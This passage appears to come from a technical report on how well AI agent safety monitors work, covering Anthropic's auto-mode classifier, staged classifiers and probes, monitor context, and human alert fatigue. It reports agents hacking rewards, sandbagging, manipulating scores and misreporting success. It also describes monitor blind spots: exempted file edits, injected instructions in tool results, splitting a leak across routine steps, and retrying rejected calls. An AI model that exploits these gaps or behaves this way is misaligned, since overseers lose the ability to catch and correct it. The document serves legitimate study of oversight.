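In the million-call stream, with its 100 dangerous calls, the first stage alone would raise about 85,000 false alerts and 93 true ones. Adding the second stage would reduce these to about 4,000 false alerts and 83 true ones. Precision would rise from 0.1% to 2%, but the company would miss ten dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. This is worthwhile if people have to read the alerts, since nobody could find 93 true alerts among 85,000 false ones.

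Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls included those that the first two tiers exempt. If they did, the false positive rate among calls that reach the classifier would be higher than 0.4%.

### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is roughly 9% to 30%, so the true recall on actions like these could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The estimate of the false positive rate is much more precise. For 40 false positives in 10,000 calls, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%, assuming the calls are independent.

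The two stages' results differ by only five or six actions. The first stage's figure is slightly odd, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, and Anthropic does not explain the fraction.

The interval also doesn't account for possible selection bias. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone or something flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to detect.

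As the first section described, most of the misses that Anthropic examined were misjudgements of consent. Anthropic adds that the classifier sometimes treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. These misjudgements may help explain the second stage's losses. Reasoning about what the user wanted clears many false positives, but it can also lead the model to infer consent that the user never gave.

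Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### Hardening against outside attacks

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

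Anthropic reports that on this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. It is also consistent with the overall figure. If the old miss rate on the second set was 12%, the new rate would be about 8%.

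As Anthropic warns, neither figure is an estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, and they were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agents to do unprompted. The 7% is also not comparable with the earlier 17%, because the two come from different kinds of cases.

Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the new version. That rate matters because a developer can always lower a classifier's miss rate by making it block more. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, provides some indirect evidence. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May contained at least one block, so at most about 10% contained a false positive. But that period may include work with the older version, and nobody has reported how many of the blocks were correct.

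### A test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, got a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files.

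Some requests name one exact target, while others are vague, such as a remark that an old job "could use attention". Fixed rules determine which targets the user authorised, based on details such as the ticket number and the owner. A change to any other target counts as dangerous. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Dangerous actions | Miss rate | Harmless actions | False positive rate |
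|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| All actions | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

The first tiers limit what the rest of the pipeline can catch. Only 64% of the dangerous actions reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of those, so auto mode caught 19% in total. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the other 36%. Anthropic exempts the edits because developers can review them later, but that reason is weaker when the files control live jobs or services, as they did in this benchmark.

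The exemption explains only part of the gap between 81% and 17%, since the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. The main reason is probably the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, often with very similar names, so the classifier had to work out which ones the user meant. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and each was conspicuous enough to be refused or flagged.

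The labels also differ, because AmPermBench counts touching any unauthorised target as dangerous, even if the damage would be small. The false positive rates differ for much the same reason as the miss rates. Most harmless calls in everyday coding look nothing like a dangerous one, while nearly every harmless action in AmPermBench closely resembles a dangerous one.

Ji and colleagues present the result as evidence that performance depends on the workload, not as a refutation of Anthropic's figures. That seems right. The 81% figure is a warning about vague requests in systems where similar resources sit close together, and an operator who expects many such requests should not rely on the 17% figure.

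When requests concerned higher-risk production systems instead of development ones, the classifier's miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It flagged more actions but was not much better at telling authorised targets from unauthorised ones. Auto mode's net benefit was small, since the agent safely completed about 42 of the 128 tasks with it and 38 without any permission check.

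The study is limited because it used one agent model and ran each request once, in April 2026. A language model labelled the actions, though it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 the human checked. The confidence interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole requests, to allow for similar errors within a request.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, suggests another limit of the design. The study ran auto mode's rules and two stages with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent, so its results concern the design and do not measure the accuracy of Anthropic's own classifier. On 682 coding tasks with a hidden hazard, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs, compared with 19.7% when the agent had no approval step. Part of that difference may come from the software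 around the agent, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the unprotected agent apparently did not.

On a second benchmark, Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. They also made a harmless version of every task with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of those at least once. Both stages of auto mode read the same text, so the second stage can't help much if that text doesn't reveal the danger.

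### Probes as the first stage

The first stage runs on every case, so even a small model can make it the most expensive part of the pipeline. Probes, the small classifiers from Gao's experiments that read a model's activations, avoid most of this cost. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

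p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Developers fit the weights to labelled examples.

A probe needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed x. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. However, only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a company that buys access to a model over the internet depends on the provider to run the probe.

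Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates on coding prompts that included samples of user traffic. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as the monitor. On very long prompts, made by adding large amounts of code to real requests, the rates were 1.2% and 0.7%.

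Other probes did far worse on long prompts. One design had a false positive rate of 1.1% on short prompts and 82% on long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would have missed the problem.

Google's researchers also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one immediately. Only the uncertain prompts in between go to the language model. If the probe flags a share f_high of harmless prompts outright and passes on a share f_mid, the false positive rate becomes:

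f = f_high + f_mid × k

This avoids second-stage checks on the obvious cases, but the second stage can no longer correct the probe's most confident false positives. It still can't catch dangerous prompts that score below the lower threshold.

Kramár and colleagues found that such a combination had a slightly lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure weights false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. The cost saving is well supported, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful because the error bars of most options overlap.

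Successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check chatbot conversations for help with dangerous weapons, show how much staging can save. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for public use. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. It ran one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

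Cunningham and colleagues compared four later set-ups. The table shows how much compute each used relative to the researchers' version of the older system, and the share of real traffic each refused.

| System | Relative compute cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150% | 0.038% |
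| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost formula accounts for the last step well. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the larger classifier's compute as 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage made up 77% of it. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055. This 7.9-fold reduction is in line with the measured drop from 27.8% to 3.5%. Some of the earlier savings came from the newer, more efficient model that the third system used as its larger classifier, rather than from staging.

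When the probe passes a conversation to the larger classifier, the final score is a weighted average of their two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Fewer than one in a hundred of these conversations end in a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.050% refusal rate over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the classifiers alongside the live service. The table shows even lower rates for the systems with a single classifier (0.038%) and a pair of ordinary classifiers (0.036%), so the paper's comparison with the 0.38% from 2025 is not good evidence that staging reduces false positives. In these tests, the clear benefit of adding the probe was that the system needed less computation. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the refusal rates are upper limits on the share of traffic wrongly refused.

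## What the monitor is shown and which harmless cases it mistakes for violations

The same command can be authorised in one session and a violation in another. A security tester's scan of a client's login server is routine if the client asked for it, but breaks the agreement and perhaps the law if the client excluded that server. A monitor that reads only the command must flag both scans or pass both. Many false positives come from such missing context.

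The operator therefore has to choose how much of the session the monitor reads. Besides the proposed call, the monitor could read the user's request, earlier calls and their results, and the agent's messages and reasoning. Longer inputs cost more, and some make the monitor less accurate.

### Scope violations in security testing

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this context a monitor needs. They work at dreadnode, a company that builds agents for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems within agreed limits, called the scope. The team wrote tasks in which the quickest route to the goal went outside the scope, and gave them to agents based on five language models. Five professional penetration testers then labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 sessions by majority vote, after reading everything that came before each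 call. They judged about 380 of the calls (7.7%) to be violations.

In an example based on one of these sessions, the agent had a support analyst's account on a helpdesk system. The user had told it to read only the tickets that this account could see and not to change who owned a ticket. The system's documentation listed an internal address for reassigning tickets, and the agent proposed using it to assign itself a hidden ticket. The command is an ordinary web request, and only the user's instructions make it a violation.

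Eight language models served as monitors, each given five different levels of context. At the first level, the monitor read a fixed policy and the proposed call. The second level added the user's request, the third added the earlier calls, and the fourth added summaries of those calls' results. The fifth level was the full transcript, which contained the complete results and the agent's messages and reasoning.

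Caldwell and colleagues compared the monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a monitor with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 0.18. The table gives the F1 of four of the eight monitors.

| Text the monitor reads | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
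|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and proposed call | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Plus the user's request | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Plus earlier calls | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Plus summaries of results | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Full transcript | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

When shown only the policy, seven of the eight monitors caught almost no violations, and the median recall was 0.5%. When they could also read the request, recall rose to between 60% and 94%.

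The figure is near zero partly because the policy required the monitor to compare each call with the user's instruction, which the monitor did not have at this level. A policy with rules that don't depend on the instruction, such as a ban on deleting shared data, would surely have caught some violations. But no policy written in advance could list the servers that a future client will exclude, so the main finding still holds.

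GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had the best score, 0.66. Caldwell and colleagues also scored each tester against the majority of the others. The testers averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so the best monitor did about as well as the lowest-scoring human expert.

### The two recommended settings

Caldwell and colleagues recommend one setting for operators who want to limit cost and another for operators who can't tolerate a missed violation. The false positive rates in the table follow from their other figures.

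| | GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | Claude Opus 4.8, request only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% | 94% |
| Precision | 50% | 39% |
| Share of calls flagged | 13% | 19% |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $3.22 | $4.20 |

For every 1,000 calls, Opus would catch about five more violations than GLM-5.2 and raise about 49 more false alerts. That is worthwhile if a missed violation is more than about nine times as bad as a false alert, which is very probably the case in penetration testing.

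The price of the model matters little if people read the alerts. At three minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts from 1,000 calls would take 6.7 hours if GLM-5.2 is the monitor and 9.4 hours if Opus is. An extra dollar for the monitor is small compared with almost three hours of an analyst's time. The price matters more when the system returns most denials to the agent and nobody reads them. GLM-5.2 with the full transcript costs $6.01 per 1,000 calls, nearly double the recommended setting, and its F1 is only 0.02 higher.

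Both precision figures would be lower in ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer, because the test tasks tempted the agents to misbehave. In the million-call stream, a false positive rate of 7.2% would produce about 72,000 false alerts a day and a precision of 0.1%. This estimate is too pessimistic, since everyday calls are easier to recognise as harmless, but it rules out using this monitor unchanged on all of a company's agents.

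The team ran each combination once and gives no confidence intervals, so small differences in F1 mean little. All the sessions came from one suite of security tasks. Two of the monitors, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, also produced some of the sessions they judged.

### Why more text can make a monitor worse

Four of the eight monitors in ScopeJudge scored best when given only the policy, the request and the proposed call. More context made them worse in different ways. When GPT-5.4-mini also read the earlier calls, its precision fell from 35% to 28% and its recall from 87% to 76%. Sonnet 4.6 flagged fewer calls, and its precision rose from 42% to 58% while its recall fell from 81% to 43%.

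One possible reason for this leniency is that the test replayed finished sessions. The history included earlier violations that had gone ahead, which could lead a model to treat such calls as acceptable. In live use, the monitor would have blocked some of those violations. Caldwell and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Other agents' opinions can also mislead a monitor. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied a model that audits the work of a chain of agents, and reports that the auditor rarely made an allegation unless an agent earlier in the chain had already raised one. With Claude models in the chain, the auditor blamed somebody in 62.6% of the cases where the work was sound but an agent had raised a false alarm, and in only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. Its instructions said that there might be no defect and that reporting none could be correct.

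Auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, roughly the third level in ScopeJudge. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could claim in them that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that a target definitely belonged to the agent, and the classifier might accept the claim.

Anthropic tested other inputs to the classifier on its set of overeager actions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

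Without the user's request, Anthropic's classifier flags harmless actions, whereas the monitors in ScopeJudge let nearly everything through. The difference probably lies in the instructions. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it produces false positives when it can't see what the user said. The ScopeJudge policy denies what the user's instruction excludes, so monitors that can't see the instruction miss violations.

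Sonnet 4.6's drop in ScopeJudge shows that an operator who changes the model or the task should compare the options again. Auto mode also used Sonnet 4.6 in March, but the drop doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, because the instructions and tasks were different and Anthropic compared its options on its own kind of cases.

### What hidden tool results cost

Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input mainly to defend against prompt injection, because planted instructions usually arrive in those results. The classifier can often judge a call without them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never sees the file, but it can still block the call because the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent.

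Other cases, such as a request to "cancel my job", do depend on the results. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a lookup may have shown that this is the user's only job, or the agent may have guessed. The command is the same either way, and the classifier can't tell where the ID came from, so it will either block some legitimate cancellations or allow some guesses. Anthropic accepts these errors in return for protection against injected text.

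Hidden results probably also contributed to the misses on Wu and colleagues' second benchmark, where the harm was inside a program. If an agent writes a program during the session, the program's text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess that text. But if the program was already on the disk, the classifier sees only its file name.

In ScopeJudge, adding summaries of tool results made little difference to the performance of the strongest monitors. It raised GLM-5.2's F1 by 0.002 and its cost by about 50%. Among open-weight models, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B gained the most, with its F1 rising from 0.52 to 0.57. ScopeJudge did not include attacks on the monitor, though. A monitor that reads tool results also reads anything an attacker has planted in them, so the summaries probably help less under attack than these figures suggest.

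### The agent's reasoning

Whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning depends on the model that does the reading and on the misconduct it is looking for.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on detecting reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting program might hard-code the answers that the test expects. The benchmark combines public data sets, and the main evaluation used 5,021 responses from six of them. The best monitor, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an area under the curve of 0.962.

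Quan and colleagues then varied what the monitor read for three models. The table gives the area under the curve. The first model was tested on nearly 5,000 responses and the other two on a fixed set of 800, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| Text the monitor reads | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Transcript without reasoning | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
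| Reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Excerpts chosen by the same model | not tested | 0.958 | 0.788 |

Removing the agent's reasoning helped the small model, hurt the strong one and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano's performance. The small model may have struggled to separate what the agent considered from what it did, though the experiment can't confirm that.

To shorten the input, the monitor first quoted the most suspicious passages and then scored only those excerpts. Qwen 3.5 Flash performed almost as well with excerpts it chose itself. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose them, however, Qwen could not score any passage that Nano left out, and its area under the curve fell to 0.879.

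METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that the value of access to an agent's reasoning also depends on the type of misconduct. In MALT, its collection of agent transcripts, this access made little difference to detecting reward hacking but was essential for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A monitor can detect a hard-coded answer from the code alone, but without the reasoning it may be unable to distinguish a deliberately weak answer from an honest one. METR cautions that many of its examples are obvious because researchers prompted the agents to misbehave, and that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript.

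It therefore makes sense to hide the model's reasoning from a monitor that blocks harmful actions, but not from one that looks for sandbagging. An operator worried about both can run two monitors. Anthropic similarly says that its classifier can catch a harmful action even if the model conceals its reasoning, and that a separate monitor can catch a suspicious plan behind actions that look harmless.

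### Honest failures that look like misconduct

Agents fail often, and an honest failure can leave the same evidence as cheating: a report of success, a high visible score, and unfinished work. Because honest failure is much more common, a monitor that flags every such case as misconduct will overwhelm reviewers with false positives.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test in which hacking and failing can look the same from the score. An agent had to check customer orders against delivery records and mark each one complete. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list marked complete, so it could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them.

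Suppose three agents are each given six orders. The first fills in all six from real delivery records but gets three wrong. The second checks three and marks all six complete. The third checks three and deletes the other three from its list. All three agents have a visible score of 100% and did half the work correctly, but only the second and third manipulated the score.

To label the sessions, Kezendirane replayed each one in a fresh simulator and recalculated the score with the suspected manipulation undone. If the score fell, the manipulation had worked. The main data were 60 sessions by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which contained 14 attempts to manipulate the score, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. (The other two involved a different trick and did not count.)

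The monitors judged the sessions under two sets of instructions. The strict version counted only two actions as manipulation, listed common honest mistakes, and required the monitors to complete a checklist before scoring the session. The broader version defined manipulation by its effect and had the monitors judge separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had manipulated the score. In the results below, the monitors read the full log of actions and a list of the changes each action had caused.

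| Monitor | Instructions | Manipulation caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strict | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broader | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Strict | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Broader | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the instructions only moved the small Llama model from one kind of error to the other. Gemini separated the two groups better with both versions of the instructions. It was also better at the task itself, completing nine of ten test runs as the agent, compared with two of ten for Llama. Kezendirane rightly does not conclude that ability alone explains the gap, because the models differ in many other ways.

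At these rates, in 1,000 sessions with 20 cases of manipulation and 200 honest failures, the Llama model with strict instructions would flag about 19 cases of manipulation and 114 honest failures. Gemini with the broader instructions would flag 13 cases of manipulation and about 6 honest failures. These figures are only indicative, since Gemini's recall was measured on 14 positive cases and has a 95% interval of 39% to 84%.

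The list of changes had mixed results, even though it came close to stating the answer. With the list, the small model under strict instructions caught 13 manipulations instead of 10, but it also flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. Gemini caught fewer manipulations with the list under both versions of the instructions.

The two fixed rules did best, but this was almost guaranteed because they test for the same two actions that Kezendirane used to label the data. Their success is a good reason to write a rule for any trick an operator already knows about, but it doesn't show how well rules would catch unknown tricks.

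Kezendirane also tested 25 scripted sessions in which the agent raised its percentage by adding and completing extra orders that nobody had asked for. Gemini flagged none of these, even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score. It correctly mentioned the extra orders in most of its explanations but did not treat them as manipulation. The Llama model, reading the log without the list of changes, flagged all 25 sessions and none of 25 similar honest failures. However, in every explanation it wrongly stated that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked that claim against the log would probably have dismissed a correct alert.

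A larger follow-up suggests that the small model was flagging ordinary work in general, rather than inflated scores in particular. Under the strict instructions, it flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes among 275 honest sessions by another agent. In nearly all of those failures, the visible score was lower than the real progress because the agent had done work without marking it complete.

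This study covers one invented task with small agents and was done by one independent researcher, so its rates won't carry over to a company's traffic. Its design is still worth copying, because a test set whose harmless cases were all successes would have hidden the 20 false positives on failures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly pairs misbehaviour with benign cases across 3,010 samples and reports misses and false alarms separately.

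Whether a false report is a violation or a harmless mistake may depend on what information the agent had. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert and its reasoning mentioned the deletion. An agent that had lost the test by accident could have written the same report, and a monitor without access to the reasoning would have had less evidence to tell the two cases apart.

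### Single calls and whole sessions

Some harm can't be detected from any single call. For example, an agent might copy a customer table to a temporary file, compress it, give it the name of a log file, and an hour later upload the day's logs to an outside service. Each step could be routine, and the leak is visible only in the sequence. Caldwell and colleagues point out that if a monitor can't see the history, an agent can also keep varying a rejected call until one version passes.

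Delegation creates a similar gap. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's request, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, and again on the second agent's full list of actions when it finishes. The later check is meant to catch cases where planted text took over the second agent while it was working. It can attach a warning to the results, but it doesn't discard them.

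Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one whole session at a time miss failures that appear only when several sessions are compared. Organised misuse and covert sabotage can produce such failures.

Reading more history for every decision gets expensive quickly. If a session has n calls of t tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything so far before each new call, it reads this many tokens in total:

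t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1) / 2

If the monitor rereads the whole session so far at each call, it reads about 10 million tokens over 200 calls of 500 tokens each, compared with 100,000 if it reads each call once. Reusing earlier processing lowers the price, but the total still grows with the square of the session's length. The operator can avoid this by having the monitor read the session once at the end, but by then it is too late to block anything.

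Very large investigations are costly even after the fact. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into an attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

Monitors seem to be less accurate on long transcripts. In RH-Detect, the four strongest monitors that covered all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two data sets of long tool-using sessions than on the rest, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these data sets also differ in task, format and labelling, so length may not be the cause. They excluded every transcript above 32,000 tokens, where length would matter most.

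In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened sessions and found that, above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the monitors rank the sessions in the wrong order. The result comes from a single simulated bank-transfer task. Length can also cause monitors to miss violations. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

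A compromise is to judge actions one at a time and add up the verdicts. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that flags a session if a language model labels one action malicious or three actions suspicious. When the model audited every action, the monitor caught 81.5% of unsafe sessions, flagged 11.8% of safe ones and used 47,800 tokens per run. Another version used fewer tokens by auditing only the actions that fixed rules selected. At first it caught 37.0% of unsafe sessions and flagged 13.2% of safe ones. After tuning, it caught 72.8%, flagged 5.9% and used 14,600 tokens per run.

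Counting verdicts this way makes false alarms more likely in long sessions. If each harmless action has an independent 1% chance of a "suspicious" verdict, the chance of three or more such verdicts is about 0.1% in a session of 20 actions and 32% in a session of 200. Operators should therefore raise the required number for longer sessions, or count only verdicts on recent actions.

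## What repeated alerts do to human reviewers

The share of true alerts that a human reviewer recognises depends on how many alerts they have already seen, how many of those were false, how long they have been working and how much time they can give each case. The calculations so far left out this variation because they treated the reviewer as one more stage with a fixed recall, such as 80%.

The term "alert fatigue" covers at least six processes with different causes. Shorter shifts may help a reviewer whose attention fades over several hours, but they do little for one who has learned that most alerts are false alarms.

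### Six processes under one name

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. After approving forty similar prompts, a person may approve the forty-first before reading it. Repetition alone can cause this, even if none of the prompts are mistaken. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Software faults paused it so often that operators pressed the key to proceed out of habit, including when the machine was about to deliver a massive overdose. Six patients received such overdoses, and three died.

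The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to an alarm that is usually false. This can be reasonable, because if only 2% of alerts are real, as in the million-call example, someone who dismisses every alert unread is right 98% of the time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe the effect as well established in human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. They add that false alarms may also harm performance on the interrupted task.

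People become less vigilant when they watch for a rare signal for a long time, even if there are no false alarms. In experiments between 1948 and 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double step. Detection reportedly fell steeply within the first 30 minutes and then stayed low.

Rarity itself also makes people miss things, and this can happen even to a well-rested reviewer. Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in images of luggage, when few images contain one. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

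An overloaded reviewer has more cases than they have time to examine. The analyst in the first section had time to examine only 36 of the day's 116 alerts properly. Even a fully attentive analyst would have had to glance at the other 80 or skip them.

The last process, over-trust, affects cases that never become alerts. When a monitor is usually right, people stop looking for problems themselves and take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. This is one form of automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid sometimes failed to warn of a problem. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the problems, while those without it missed 3%.

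Each process should leave a different pattern in a reviewer's record.

| Process | What makes it worse | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | More prompts that look alike | Responses get quicker and less careful with each prompt, even if no alert was false |
| Cry-wolf effect | A larger share of false alerts | Responses recover once precision improves |
| Loss of vigilance | More time on watch without a break | Misses rise during a shift and fall after a rest |
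| Rare targets | A lower base rate among the cases shown | Misses are high from the start |
| Overload | More alerts per hour of review time | Misses rise on busy days and fall on quiet ones |
| Over-trust | A monitor that is nearly always right | Misses occur among cases the monitor did not flag |

Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. A more precise monitor weakens the cry-wolf effect, but people may then be more likely to assume that no alert means no problem. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026) argues that people over-trust monitors more as the monitors improve, and that the misses are hard to trace because nobody made a decision about them. A consultant wrote the article and it offers no data, but its argument fits the flight-simulation result.

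### Drug alerts and security alarms

Researchers have studied alert fatigue in medicine for much longer than in AI. Prescribing software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact, and they can accept or override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) covered 44 studies in an unreviewed preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an analysis of 16 studies, found a rate of 90%.

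An override doesn't prove fatigue, because the clinician may already know about the interaction and plan to watch for it, or may have dealt with the same alert a month earlier. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against treating overrides as a synonym for inattention or unsafe care. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate don't help much, because they range from 3.2% to over 90% in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review. Such a wide range suggests that the studies were not measuring the same thing. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

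Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded or because they become desensitised over months (habituation). They used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If they were becoming desensitised, they should accept a new reminder often at first and then less and less.

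The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per patient visit. By that estimate, a clinician who gets two more reminders per visit than a colleague accepts about half as large a share (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher.

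The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Clinicians seem to have coped with long days, but not with many reminders about the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also didn't fall over time.

This favours overload and useless repetition over habituation, but not decisively. The test for habituation covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians, and an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline, with responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The 30% figure also comes from comparing clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show what would happen if a clinic removed one reminder per visit. Overload also doesn't explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders.

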